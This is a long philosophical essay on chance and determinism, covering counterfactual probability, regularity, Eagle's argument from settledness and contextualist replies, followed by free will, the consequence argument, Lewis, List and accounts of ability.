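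Lyon therefore proposes a third kind of probability, which he calls counterfactual probability. He uses Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that will not go through a round hole. A description of the particles that blocked the peg leaves out the fact that other particles would have blocked it if someone had turned the peg. Similarly, the probability of melting measures how little the melting depended on the exact arrangement of molecules. This is an objective fact about ice that a complete description of one melting cube leaves out. Lyon suggests measuring it by how similar the alternative arrangements are to the actual one, so he still needs to justify a measure.

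Even if probabilities can explain why one ice cube melts, it is less clear that they can explain the whole pattern of such events if they only summarize it. On Loewer's theory, the distribution belongs to the best system partly because ice rarely grows in warm water. Emery asks whether the distribution can then explain why this is rare. She gives a partial answer on behalf of people who identify chances with frequencies. How often systems start in certain states is a different fact from how often they end up in others, so the first can help explain the second. The initial frequencies remain unexplained.

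Loewer accepts that nothing explains the initial distribution, and regards the wish for laws that produce events as a remnant of theology. Maudlin thinks this leaves something out. If atoms decay according to an irreducibly chancy law, he thinks, the law is a fact beyond the decays themselves and can help explain them. Humean laws cannot explain in that way. This disagreement is about laws in general, and it would arise for Newton's laws of motion even if physics contained no probabilities.

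Chen argues that one can treat the Past Hypothesis as a law without being a Humean, by taking laws to be basic facts that limit what can happen. He admits that this leaves open what it means for a law to give initial states a probability. Perhaps laws can constrain the initial state to different degrees. Or perhaps they exclude every initial state that is not typical, in which case a universe where ice regularly grew in warm water would be physically impossible, not just extremely improbable.

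## Possible, settled and certain: what a chance of zero or one implies

An event can have a probability of exactly zero and still be possible. This matters for the claim that chances in deterministic physics are only zero or one, because people who accept that a determined event has a chance of one often conclude that it is necessary or bound to happen, which does not follow from the number alone.

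### Probability zero and impossibility

Suppose someone picks a point at random from a line one metre long, with equal stretches of the line equally probable. Each exact point has probability zero, because if each had a larger probability, the total for enough points would exceed one, as it did for the starting times on Norton's dome. The person still picks some point, so an outcome that had probability zero happens, and picking a different point, which had probability one, does not.

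*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes a dart that can land in infinitely many equally probable positions, and concludes that events of probability zero "occur all the time". Many philosophers, including Lewis, have wanted to avoid this by adopting regularity, the rule that only impossible events have probability zero. It seems sensible that a possible event should be more probable than an impossible one. Regularity also has support from betting, since someone who gives an event a credence of zero should accept a bet in which they lose something valuable if it happens and gain nothing if it does not, which seems irrational if the event could happen.

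Defenders of regularity can give each point on the line an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson found a case in which even this fails. Let p be the probability that an endless series of fair coin tosses lands heads every time. The tosses from the second one onwards also form an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads should be p as well. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, so

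p = 1/2 × p,

and only p = 0 satisfies this equation.

The dartboard shows another problem with regularity. Suppose an endless series of lines runs from the centre to the edge, each one radian (about 57 degrees) further round than the last. No two lines coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of full turns. Turning the pattern by one radian moves each line to the place of the next, leaving the original pattern without its first line. Under regularity the missing line has a probability above zero, so the dart is less likely to hit the turned pattern than the original, even though the two differ only by a rotation. Chances that obey regularity therefore cannot come from laws that treat all directions alike. Standard probability theory avoids the problem by giving both patterns probability zero.

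Regularity would not help the chance incompatibilist anyway. If "impossible" means logically impossible, regularity gives tails a chance above zero even when the laws and the past guarantee heads, because tails is still logically possible. The incompatibilist would have to count an event as impossible whenever the laws and the past rule it out, and then a chance of zero would again add nothing to the fact that they rule it out.

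Eagle (2011) holds that something has a chance above zero exactly when it can happen, and a chance of one exactly when it must. He replies to the dart example that nobody can make a dart with a point of zero size, so hitting one exact point is possible in the abstract but cannot happen. He also regards the exact centre of an ordinary dart, which would have to land somewhere, as an idealisation. This may be right about real darts, but it is less convincing for Newton's mechanics, where every particle has an exact position and these positions are needed to determine how a coin will land.

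### Five ideas behind "bound to happen"

At least five different ideas can lie behind the claim that something is certain or bound to happen:

- Logically necessary: a tossed coin will either land heads or not land heads, whatever the laws of nature are.
- Required by the laws alone: in Newton's mechanics, two balls that collide far from anything else have the same total momentum afterwards as before. This holds for every starting state, but it could fail in a world with other laws.
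- Required by the laws and the past: Keller's idealised coin, launched heads up at 2.4 metres per second and 38 turns a second, lands tails. The laws alone do not require this, since a spin of 39 turns a second gives heads.
- Settled: a radium atom decayed last night. If radioactive decay is chancy, nothing beforehand required the atom to decay, but it is now settled that it did.
- Predictable: some of the atoms in a gram of radium will decay next year. If decay is chancy, the laws and the past allow every atom to survive, but about 10¹⁸ decays are expected, and anyone can safely predict at least one.

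The claim that Keller's coin "could not have landed heads" is true in the third sense and false in the first two. Predictability is separate, because it depends on what observers know. Spectators cannot predict a coin toss even when it is determined, and they can predict that radium will decay even if no law guarantees it. Bradley lists chance, indeterminism, unpredictability and randomness as concepts that people often use interchangeably but perhaps should not.

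Being settled is the hardest idea to define. Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, does not analyse it but distinguishes it from several related ideas. Being unsettled differs from being unknown, because someone who arrives late at a meeting may not know that the others have already voted on the main question, even though the vote is settled. It also differs from vagueness. It may be unclear whether a greenish colour counts as blue, but no later event will decide this, whereas the toss of a chancy coin is soon settled. In principle, someone could even know an unsettled outcome, for example from a crystal ball that gave them information from the future.

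An unsettled statement can also be true. A chancy coin will either land heads or not, so one of the two predictions is true even if nothing yet settles which. So "this will happen" is a weaker claim than "this is bound to happen". Eagle therefore rejects a quick argument for incompatibilism based on the claims that determinism guarantees a fact about how the future will go and that an unsettled future would have no such fact.

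### The argument from settledness

Eagle then sets out a longer argument against non-trivial chances in a deterministic world:

1. If an outcome has a non-trivial chance at a certain time, it is unsettled at that time whether the outcome will happen.
2. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle everything about the future at every time.
3. Suppose that some outcome in a deterministic world has a non-trivial chance at a certain time.
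4. By step 1, it is unsettled at that time whether the outcome will happen.
5. By step 2, it is settled at that time whether the outcome will happen.
6. Nothing can be both settled and unsettled at once, so no outcome in a deterministic world has a non-trivial chance.

Eagle supports the first step by noting that denying it sounds contradictory: "it is already settled that the coin will land heads, but there is still some chance that it won't". The step also explains why chance and settledness change together. When Lewis's labyrinth walker reaches the centre, the chance of success becomes 100% and success becomes settled at the same moment.

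Eagle thinks this argument is harder to escape than Schaffer's argument from possibility, because "possible" has many meanings. Each side can accept, on its own reading, that whatever has a chance must be possible, and the debate reaches a stalemate. "Settled" seems to leave less room for different readings. Once a committee has voted, the matter is settled even if someone's summary of the meeting leaves out the vote. Likewise, a record of heads and tails may omit the exact state that determines the next toss, but the next toss is still settled.

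Poker gives some reason to doubt the first step. Suppose two players have bet all their chips and shown their cards, and one of them will win only if the last card is a heart. Eight cards are visible, four of them hearts, so nine of the 44 unseen cards are hearts and the player's chance of winning is 9/44, or about 20%. Handfield and Wilson note that televised tournaments display such chances as the game goes on. The order of the deck has already settled who will win, yet few viewers would find the display contradictory. Eagle holds that when a matter is already settled, only ignorance is involved, so the 20% would be an epistemic probability. List and Pivato would probably agree, since they say the same about dice already thrown behind a screen.

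A compatibilist who counts the 20% as a chance would have to accept chances for outcomes already settled. Emery observes that compatibilists may face a similar result about the past, because if chance depends only on the large-scale past, microscopic events that have already happened might still have chances between zero and one. She adds that compatibilists might not have to accept such chances. Her doubts about any fundamental difference between past and future also apply here.

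Eagle's second step relies on the premises that the past and the laws are settled, and that anything that follows from settled facts is also settled. In a deterministic world the future follows from the past and the laws, so it is settled too. The weak point is the assumption that the laws are already settled. Eagle derives it from the principle that the laws would be the same in any future consistent with them, so no future event could make a difference to them. This principle is hard to deny if, as many philosophers think, laws govern events and do not depend on them.

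### Laws that depend on the future

On best-system theories such as Lewis's, the laws summarise everything that ever happens, including what has not happened yet, so the principle fails. If a coin that will land heads had landed tails, either the past or the laws would have had to be different too. People who believe in governing laws say the past would have been different, while Lewis's followers can say the laws would have been different instead.

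Eagle illustrates this with a deterministic world in which about half of all coin tosses land heads, assuming that this pattern is enough to give heads a chance of one half. Suppose there are 2,000 tosses in the whole history of this world, and the first 1,000 have produced 500 heads. If each remaining toss has a one-half chance of landing heads, the chance that they all do is about one in 10³⁰¹. If that happened, 1,500 of the 2,000 tosses would have landed heads, and the best summary would give heads a chance closer to three quarters. Philosophers call this an undermining future, because the laws give it some chance of happening but would not be the laws if it did.

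The first step of Eagle's argument implies that an outcome with even this tiny chance is unsettled. Halfway through the tosses, it is therefore also unsettled whether the chance of heads is one half. The deterministic laws are unsettled too, because together with the actual past they rule out 1,000 heads in a row, and they would be false if that past led to such a run. The laws and the past still entail the future, but the second step fails because the laws, and therefore what follows from them, are not yet settled.

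This reply shows that compatibilism is coherent, but it does not give incompatibilists a reason to accept it. The example assumes that the chance of heads is one half in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists deny this. If the only chances are zero and one, the run of heads has a chance of zero, and it is unclear what else could make the future unsettled. Eagle defends the assumption by saying that he is testing a premise of an argument for incompatibilism, and that such an argument cannot take incompatibilism for granted.

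The main drawback of this reply is that it gives up the idea that whatever the past and the laws determine is settled, which Eagle considers "about as plausible as anything in philosophy". On this view, even next year's solar eclipses need not be settled. Eagle suggests that people with no stake in the dispute might prefer to accept the incompatibilist's conclusion. The reply is also available only to people who think that laws summarise events, though Eagle says almost all compatibilists do.

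It is also unclear in what sense the world is deterministic if the best summary contains only probabilistic laws. Eagle prefers Glynn's idea that different subjects, such as physics and genetics, can have their own best systems. This problem does not arise for Loewer's system, which contains Newton's laws as well as a probability distribution.

### What speakers hold fixed

The other reply is that "possible", "chance" and perhaps "settled" change their meaning with the conversation. It draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977), which treats modal words as relative to a body of facts. Roughly, something must be so, in view of certain facts, if it follows from them, and it can be so if it is compatible with them. Lewis's example is "I can speak Finnish". Someone who has never studied Finnish can speak it in view of having a human larynx, which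 a dog lacks, but cannot in view of their schooling. Both statements are true, and they seem to conflict only if one ignores the facts each speaker has in mind.

In a 2011 paper, Eagle applies this account to chance. He argues that "some chance" depends on background facts in the same way as "can", because it sounds plainly false to say that a coin can't land tails but has some chance of landing tails. Given a coin's shape and the way people toss coins, it can land tails and has some chance of doing so. Given the exact state of the world and the laws, it may have no chance of landing tails. Both statements are objective, because whether tails is compatible with a given set of facts isn't a matter of opinion.

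Physics does not pick out a single correct background, such as the state of the coin and its immediate surroundings, because it does not determine which region counts as immediate. Newton's mechanics sets no limit on speed, so something from outside any given region could arrive in time to affect the toss. In special relativity, the exact state of everything within about 150,000 kilometres is enough to fix how a half-second toss ends, but the state of the room alone is not. On Kratzer's account, physics does not have to pick out a background, because the conversation determines which facts matter.

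This approach gives up what Handfield and Wilson call the Chance Exclusion Principle, that an event cannot have two different chances at the same time. If they are right to reject it, the poker player's chance of winning is 9/44 relative to the visible cards, and zero or one relative to the order of the deck.

If "settled" works the same way, both sides of the dispute about determinism can be right. Someone who says that an ordinary coin toss is unsettled has in mind facts that leave the result open. Someone who says that the past and the laws settle everything counts the exact past and the laws among the facts. The contradiction in Eagle's argument then disappears, because steps 4 and 5 use "settled" relative to different facts.

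Anyone who presents the argument has to mention determinism, which brings the past and the laws into the conversation. "The coin has a 50% chance of landing heads" can be true in a deterministic world, but Eagle thinks "the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads in a deterministic world" cannot, at least in ordinary conversation. The incompatibilist is therefore likely to be right whenever the two sides discuss the question. Lewis noticed that it is easy to bring new facts into a conversation and hard to ignore them again, but he saw no reason to think the stricter way of speaking is closer to the truth.

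Eagle uses the same idea to answer a puzzle of Loewer's. It seems to be a law that ice melts in warm water, and this law seems to need objective probabilities, but determinism seems to rule out such probabilities. Eagle replies that when people have Newton's laws in mind, they should not call the melting of ice a law, because Newton's laws allow ice not to melt in warm water. When people do call it a law, they are not thinking about the underlying deterministic laws.

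This is a serious problem, because statistical mechanics uses Newton's laws and probabilities together. A physicist explaining why ice melts has both in mind, and Eagle's reply to Loewer seems to leave no conversation in which that explanation works. A defender could answer that Newton's laws alone do not make every chance zero or one, since only the laws and the exact state together fix what the ice will do, and the physicist's explanation mentions only the large-scale state. This seems a better description of physics, but it departs from Eagle's view that mentioning a deterministic world is enough to make it false that a coin has a 50% chance of heads. In his later paper, Eagle grants that some may wonder whether a defence that holds only in certain conversations is "compatibilism enough".

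## Avoidable and unavoidable outcomes in a deterministic world

If the past and the laws determine whether a sick person will recover, it can seem pointless to call a doctor. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero's *de Fato* (English translation 1914), which dates from 44 BC, gives it in roughly this form:

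1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that one can leave out the word "fate" and start from the claim that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover.

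The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected this argument. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Likewise, if Milo is going to wrestle at the Olympic games, he must have an opponent. Chrysippus called such pairs of events confatal, meaning that fate includes both or neither. When only treatment can save a patient, the recovery and the call to the doctor are confatal, so it is false that the patient will recover whether or not they call.

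Determinism therefore does not imply fatalism, the view that the outcome is the same whatever people do. The laws often count against fatalism. For example, the laws by which the medicine cures the patient also imply that the infection would have killed the patient without treatment.

Chrysippus's answer explains why it is worth calling the doctor. But if a patient dies without calling, fate included the failure to call, and one can still ask whether the patient could have called. Cicero reports that the logician Diodorus thought not, because he held that whatever will happen is unavoidable and whatever will not happen is impossible. Chrysippus disagreed, and held that a jewel can break even if it never will.

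Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, offered a better argument than the Idle Argument. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then all events belong to one tightly connected web, necessity governs them, and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, he concluded, so not everything happens by fate. He could accept that medicine works and still object that, if everything were fated, the patient would have no power over whether to take it.

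### Four towns below four dams

Suppose that every event in a country is determined, and that four of its towns each lie on a river below a dam. The reservoirs are full, so whatever flows in also flows out. Each river can carry 600 cubic metres a second past its town without flooding. A big storm sends down 900 cubic metres a second, and some of the dams have a gate that can divert 400 of that into an empty valley.

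- At Ashby, the storm comes and the operator leaves the gate shut. The river carries 900 cubic metres a second and floods the town. With the gate open, it would have carried 500, and the town would have stayed dry.
- At Barton, the storm comes and the dam has no gate. The town floods.
- At Carlow, the storm comes and the operator opens the gate. The river carries 500, and the town stays dry. With the gate shut, it would have flooded.
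- At Denby, no storm comes. The river carries 100 and the town stays dry, whether the gate is open or shut.

| | A different action at the dam would have changed the outcome | No action at the dam would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flood (chance one) | Ashby | Barton |
| No flood (chance zero) | Carlow | Denby |

If the only chances are zero and one, the chance of a flood is the same at Ashby as at Barton, and the same at Carlow as at Denby. But anyone investigating the two floods would ask why the operator at Ashby did nothing, and would recommend building a gate at Barton. A fatalist has to put all four towns in the right-hand column, but a determinist does not, because the laws that determine how the water flows with the gate shut also determine how it would flow with the gate open.

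Chances between zero and one do not make an outcome avoidable either. Suppose the laws are chancy after all, and the storm at Barton has a chance of one half. The flood then also has a chance of one half, but nobody at the dam can do anything about it.

A town's place in the table also depends on which time and whose actions we consider. Nobody at Barton could have kept the water out on the day of the storm. But if the town council rejected a plan for a gate ten years earlier, a different vote would have kept the town dry, and on that longer view Barton belongs beside Ashby.

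The table does not yet show that the flood at Ashby was avoidable. An outcome is avoidable if an agent is able to do something that would prevent it. Opening the gate would have prevented the flood, but the past and the laws of nature had determined that the operator would leave it shut. Compatibilists think that people in a deterministic world can have free will, and incompatibilists deny it. Their main dispute is over whether the operator was still able to open the gate.

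### Avoidance in the Game of Life

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that determinism does not make everything inevitable. He defines determinism as the thesis that "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future", and illustrates it with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, every cell follows the same rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off.

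Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The two end cells each have one neighbour on, so they go off. The middle cell has two and stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again. The starting grid determines every later one.

Larger patterns behave in more interesting ways. A glider is a group of five cells that moves across the grid. An eater can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. A grid of a million by a million cells has 2 to the power of a trillion possible starting arrangements, so enthusiasts cannot find good designs by trying them all. They think in terms of gliders and eaters, and they build patterns that block, dodge or survive collisions. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets out the argument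 that Dennett draws from this:

1. In some deterministic worlds, there are avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So in some deterministic worlds, some things are avoided.
3. Whatever is avoided is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett argues that people can avoid things even in a deterministic world. Someone who ducks a baseball avoids being hit, he says, even though the ball was never really going to hit them, because seeing it made them duck. This is his answer to the objection that real avoidance means stopping something that was going to happen, which is impossible in a deterministic world because everything that was going to happen does happen.

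Steward accepts this answer for the sake of argument and finds a more serious problem. Dennett's avoiders avoid things that never happen, such as the flood at Carlow. But when incompatibilists say that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable, they mean everything that does happen. They can agree that Carlow avoided a flood and still hold that the flood at Ashby was inevitable. Dennett's examples therefore do not show that anything that happens in a deterministic world could have been otherwise.

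Steward then tries to improve the argument. Perhaps Carlow can be said to have avoided a flood only if it could have flooded, in which case its staying dry was not inevitable. Dennett then has to explain how anything else could have happened when only one future is physically possible. He and Christopher Taylor argue that when we ordinarily say what could have happened, we do not hold every detail of the situation fixed. The philosopher J. L. Austin once missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. According to Dennett, this is true if Austin holes the putt in some worlds that differ slightly from ours. If we held every detail fixed, we would also have to say that a steamship travelling at 20 knots cannot do 25.

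Steward replies that if "possible" can be broad or narrow in this way, so can "inevitable". The outcome at Carlow was inevitable if we hold fixed the exact conditions and the laws, but not if we allow small differences in the conditions. Dennett suggests that "inevitable" must mean "unavoidable by some agent", because of where the word comes from. Steward answers that "impossible" also comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet people use it about things that have nothing to do with agents. Besides, people who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the actual situation, so hearing what they could have done in a slightly different one may not reassure them.

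I find this criticism convincing. The Game of Life shows that avoiding harm is a real skill that some things in a deterministic world have and others lack, but not that Ashby's operator, who failed to use that skill, could have used it.

Steward's own account of "could" is more favourable to the operator. Similar worlds show what would or might have happened, but a beginner might also have holed Austin's putt by luck. On her account, "Austin could have holed it" means that he had the ability to hole it that day, in the actual world, whether or not he succeeded. By the same reasoning, an operator who knew how to open a working gate, and had time, could have opened it.

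Steward argues that if determinism means only one future is possible, it contradicts the everyday truth that things could have gone differently, so we would need a very good reason to believe it. She notes that her points may not all hold for other definitions. The usual definition of determinism does not mention what is possible, so it takes a further argument to conclude that the operator could not have opened the gate.

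### The consequence argument

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, we have no say over our own actions. Under determinism, what we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before our birth. We have no say over either, so van Inwagen concludes that we have no say over what follows from them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains his formal version. Let N(p) mean that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. Van Inwagen uses two rules:

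- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p) and N(if p then q), then N(q).

Now let H be the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, L all the laws of nature, and P any truth, such as that the gate at Ashby stayed shut. The argument has seven steps:

1. It is logically necessary that if H and L are true, P is true. (This is determinism.)
2. So it is logically necessary that if H is true, then if L is true, P is true.
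3. So N(if H, then if L then P), by Alpha.
4. N(H), because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. So N(if L then P), by Beta from steps 3 and 4.
6. N(L), because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. So N(P), by Beta from steps 5 and 6.

Van Inwagen's argument avoids the fatalist's mistake. A fatalist may argue that if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, it must rain tomorrow, so the rain is necessary. But only the link between the truth and the rain is necessary. Van Inwagen claims that nobody had a choice about the gate being shut, not that this was logically necessary, and he starts from the premise that nobody has a choice about H or L. He does not assume that actions make no difference, so Chrysippus's answer does not refute his argument. The argument does not use probability either, so it does not matter whether the chance of a shut gate was one.

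The argument depends mostly on Beta, the rule that if nobody has a choice about one truth, and nobody has a choice about whether a second is true if the first is, then nobody has a choice about the second. Beta seems right in simple cases. Nobody had a choice about whether the storm would come to Barton, and on the day nobody had a choice about whether the town would flood if it came, so nobody then had a choice about the flood. Van Inwagen's example is that if nobody has a choice about whether the Sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether its explosion would end all life, then nobody has a choice about whether life ends.

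In *A timid response to the consequence argument*, McKenna argues that such examples do not give Beta enough support unless they already assume what incompatibilists want to prove. The two examples here differ importantly from Ashby because the storm and the explosion would have had their effects whatever anyone did, whereas the chain of causes that led to the Ashby flood included the operator's own decision. For someone who thinks this difference matters, the fact that Beta works for Barton is no reason to accept it for Ashby.

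An older reply takes "the operator was able to open the gate" to mean "the operator would have opened it if they had tried". On this definition, steps 4 and 6 are true, because nobody could change the distant past or the laws by trying. But step 7 is false, because the gate would have opened if the operator had tried. Beta must therefore be invalid. Incompatibilists answer that Beta is more plausible than any such definition, and that even compatibilists have given up the simplest ones. Suppose the operator had been too terrified even to try to move. It may still be true that the gate would have opened if they had tried, but it seems wrong to say that they were able to open it.

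### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta that does not depend on a theory of ability. They first showed that van Inwagen's rules imply that if N(p) and N(q), then N(p and q). It is logically necessary that if p is true, then if q is true, both are true. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about this, and applying Beta twice gives N(p and q).

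Suppose a fair coin lies in a drawer and nobody ever tosses it, although someone could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody could have made sure that it did. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But someone did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it. So the new rule fails, and since Alpha is hard to doubt, Beta must be invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

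He repaired the argument by redefining N, so that N(p) means that p is true and that nobody can, or ever could, do anything such that p might be false if they did it. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield instead kept the original N and weakened the rule. Under their rule, if nobody has a choice about p, and p logically entails q, then nobody has a choice about q. "The coin does not land heads" does not entail that it lands neither way, so the weaker rule does not apply to the coin. It does apply to the past and the laws, which together entail that the gate stays shut. The repaired argument has only two premises, determinism and the claim that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together.

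The coin example therefore refutes van Inwagen's first formulation but leaves the main idea almost intact. Rejecting the repaired versions requires disputing their assumptions about the past, the laws or ability.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis did so in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He treated the argument as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. His example was raising his hand to vote at a meeting, but the gate works equally well. Suppose the world is deterministic and the operator left the gate shut but was able to open it. If they had opened it, either the distant past or the laws would have been different, so the operator would seem to have an incredible ability to change one or the other.

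Lewis accepts that the past or the laws would have been different, but denies that this gives the operator an incredible ability. He separates two claims:

- The operator was able to do something such that, if they had done it, a law would have been broken.
- The operator was able to do something that would itself have broken a law, or caused something else to break one.

A compatibilist has to accept only the weaker claim, which does not concern what the operator could cause. Lewis illustrates the stronger claim with someone who could throw a stone faster than light. That person would have an incredible power, because the stone's flight would violate a law. Opening a gate does not violate a law or cause a violation.

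Under Lewis's theory of what would have happened, if the operator had opened the gate, history would have been the same until shortly before the decision. Then a small violation of our laws, perhaps in the operator's brain, would have led to the decision. The act would not have caused the violation, because the violation would have come first. If one keeps the laws the same instead, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang, but the operator would not have caused that either.

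Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, points out that Lewis must reject the principle that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. Lewis's defenders see little harm in rejecting it, because exercising any ability depends on circumstances outside our control, whether or not determinism is true.

Incompatibilists answer that even the weaker claim is hard to believe. We take the past and the laws to limit our abilities, and the simplest way to understand this limit is that we can do only what requires neither to be different. Fischer (2003), in a review of *Freedom Evolves*, describes freedom as the power "to add to the given past", with the laws held fixed. He argues that people who are deliberating picture several paths that branch off from the same past, and that a benefit on one of these paths is a reason to act only if they can reach that path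 from where they are.

This view is appealing in cases like that of a traveller whose nine o'clock train never left the depot. The traveller cannot catch the train, however fast they can run, because catching it would require a past in which it set out. Incompatibilists think determinism puts the operator at Ashby in a similar position, because opening the gate would also require a different past or different laws. Compatibilists can reply that the traveller would fail however hard they tried, whereas nothing would have stopped the operator if they had reached for the lever.

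Lewis's view of laws creates another difficulty. Van Inwagen objected that on Lewis's account, acting freely in a deterministic world would require an ability to perform miracles. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, rejects this objection but thinks Lewis cannot rule out that people have such an ability. If the laws only summarise what happens, it is not obvious why they should limit what anyone can do. Beebee thinks a broadly conditional account of ability would solve the problem, but incompatibilists reject accounts of that kind.

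Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, explains how Lewis's distinction affects the formal argument. If "nobody has a choice" refers to the weaker kind of ability, we do have a choice about the laws, and step 6 is false. If it refers to the stronger kind, step 6 is true, but Beta fails, because the operator was able to open the gate but not to break a law. Either way, van Inwagen's conclusion does not follow. But this reply assumes that the operator was able to open the gate, which incompatibilists deny. *Breakin' the Law* accepts that a reply like Lewis's is adequate against the consequence argument, but holds that it fails against a stronger argument about whether determined agents have any opportunity to do otherwise.

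### Options at the level of agents

Christian List, who developed the theory of emergent chance with Marcus Pivato, rejects how the argument is set up. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, List (2015) distinguishes the physical level of description from the agential level, which describes people, their reasons and their actions. Many exact arrangements of particles can underlie the same agential state, such as "the operator has heard the alarm and is deciding what to do". Under the laws of physics, some of these arrangements lead to an open gate and others to a shut one. A complete history of what the operator has thought and done so far therefore leaves both actions open, just as a record of letters from the doubling rule left the next letter open.

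List agrees with incompatibilists that a free agent must really be able to do otherwise. In *Mechanical Choices*, List (2022) holds that the conditional reading of this ability, on which the agent would have acted otherwise under other conditions, is too weak. He thinks agents have the ability in the full sense because it belongs to the agential level, where determinism does not hold. On his view, van Inwagen makes a category mistake by moving from the state of every particle to a claim about what a person can do.

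List defines an option as open to an agent if it continues the agent's past at the agential level. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, makes two objections. One is that this definition already assumes that the exact physical past does not limit what the agent can do, so it cannot support an argument for compatibilism.

Claims that combine the physical and agential levels are not category mistakes. List himself relies on such a claim when he says that the physical facts determine the agential facts. Ordinary speech also combines the levels. For example, someone can truly say that they can try to stop a virus from spreading but cannot stop it from mutating, although a mutation is a physical event.

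Birch then rebuilds the consequence argument to include both levels. The initial physical state of the universe, the laws of physics, and the rule that assigns an agential state to each physical state together entail that the operator leaves the gate shut. If the operator can do nothing about any of these three, they can do nothing about the gate. Birch defines N more precisely than van Inwagen does. N(p) means that no future open to the agent makes p false, and Beta is valid under this definition.

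The argument depends on the bridging principle that a future is open to an agent only if it continues the exact physical past. Birch admits that a compatibilist can resist the argument by denying this principle, but thinks many will not want to, because they agree that nobody can do what is physically impossible. List would probably deny it, since he has argued that the "can" of agents does not exist at the level of particles.

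List's critics doubt that this answers the original worry. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* objects that he does not engage with the traditional problem of free will. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, note that traditional compatibilists must deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and that both denials have drawbacks. They criticise List and two other philosophers who offer newer routes to compatibilism.

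List's theory describes a real feature of the world, since a person's thoughts and actions so far usually leave several actions open. An incompatibilist can accept this and still reply that the operator's exact physical state left only one action open. List defines the operator's options by their thoughts and actions so far, and the disagreement is about whether physical details missing from that description also limit what a person can do.

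### What "able" has to mean

In all these disputes, both sides agree about what would have happened if the operator had opened the gate, but disagree about what it takes to be able to open it.

In a strict sense, someone can do something only if their doing it is compatible with the exact past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, nobody can, in this sense, do anything except what they actually do. The operator at Ashby could not have opened the gate, and the operator at Carlow could not have left it shut. Every flood that happens is then unavoidable, Ashby's as much as Barton's.

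In an ordinary sense, someone is able to do something if they have the skill and the opportunity and nothing stands in their way. By this standard, Ashby's operator was able to open the gate, while nobody at Barton had a gate to open. Lewis left an outline of a similar account when he died in 2001. As Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain, it says that someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". Clear examples would be a jammed lever or, for someone who wants to play the piano, not having one. *Lewis's Nihil Obstat* discusses the outline and considers two things that determinism might add to the obstacles: the past together with the laws, and the agent's own preferences. Lewis needs to exclude both. It is easy to see why an operator's preference for finishing a card game should not count as an obstacle to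 opening the gate, but harder to say why a severe phobia should, since both are states of the operator's mind that lead to a shut gate.

The choice between the strict and the ordinary sense also depends on why the past seems fixed. Incompatibilists tend to think the past is necessary in a way the future is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests compatibilists can instead explain its apparent fixity by the fact that causes come before their effects. Deliberation causes choices, and choices cause actions, but no choice causes anything in the past. If that is all "fixed" means, the operator's choice could still have made the difference between a flood and a dry town, even though it could not have affected the distant past.

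The strict sense matters because someone who blames the operator may want to know whether the operator could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, and the ordinary sense does not answer that. But avoidability in the strict sense does not guarantee control. If the operator's decision had depended on a chancy event in the brain, opening the gate would have been compatible with the past and the laws, and opening it and leaving it closed could each have had a chance of one half. Critics of incompatibilism reply that such an event would be like a roulette wheel in the operator's head and would not make the decision any more up to the operator. Incompatibilists such as Robert Kane answer that a person's reasons can cause a choice without determining it. Fischer agrees with the incompatibilists that determinism seems to rule out the freedom to do otherwise, but thinks that moral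 responsibility does not require that freedom. He thinks responsibility depends on whether the operator was suitably sensitive to reasons, such as the sound of the alarm and the danger to the town.

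## Speaking of risk when the outcome is already determined

An inquiry into a near miss may conclude that there was a one in ten chance of disaster. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws had already fixed that no disaster would happen, so it is not obvious what this conclusion means. People can mean at least three things by it:

- Evidence: what people knew at the time supported a degree of belief of one tenth that disaster would follow.
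- Frequency: situations of the same kind end in disaster about one time in ten.
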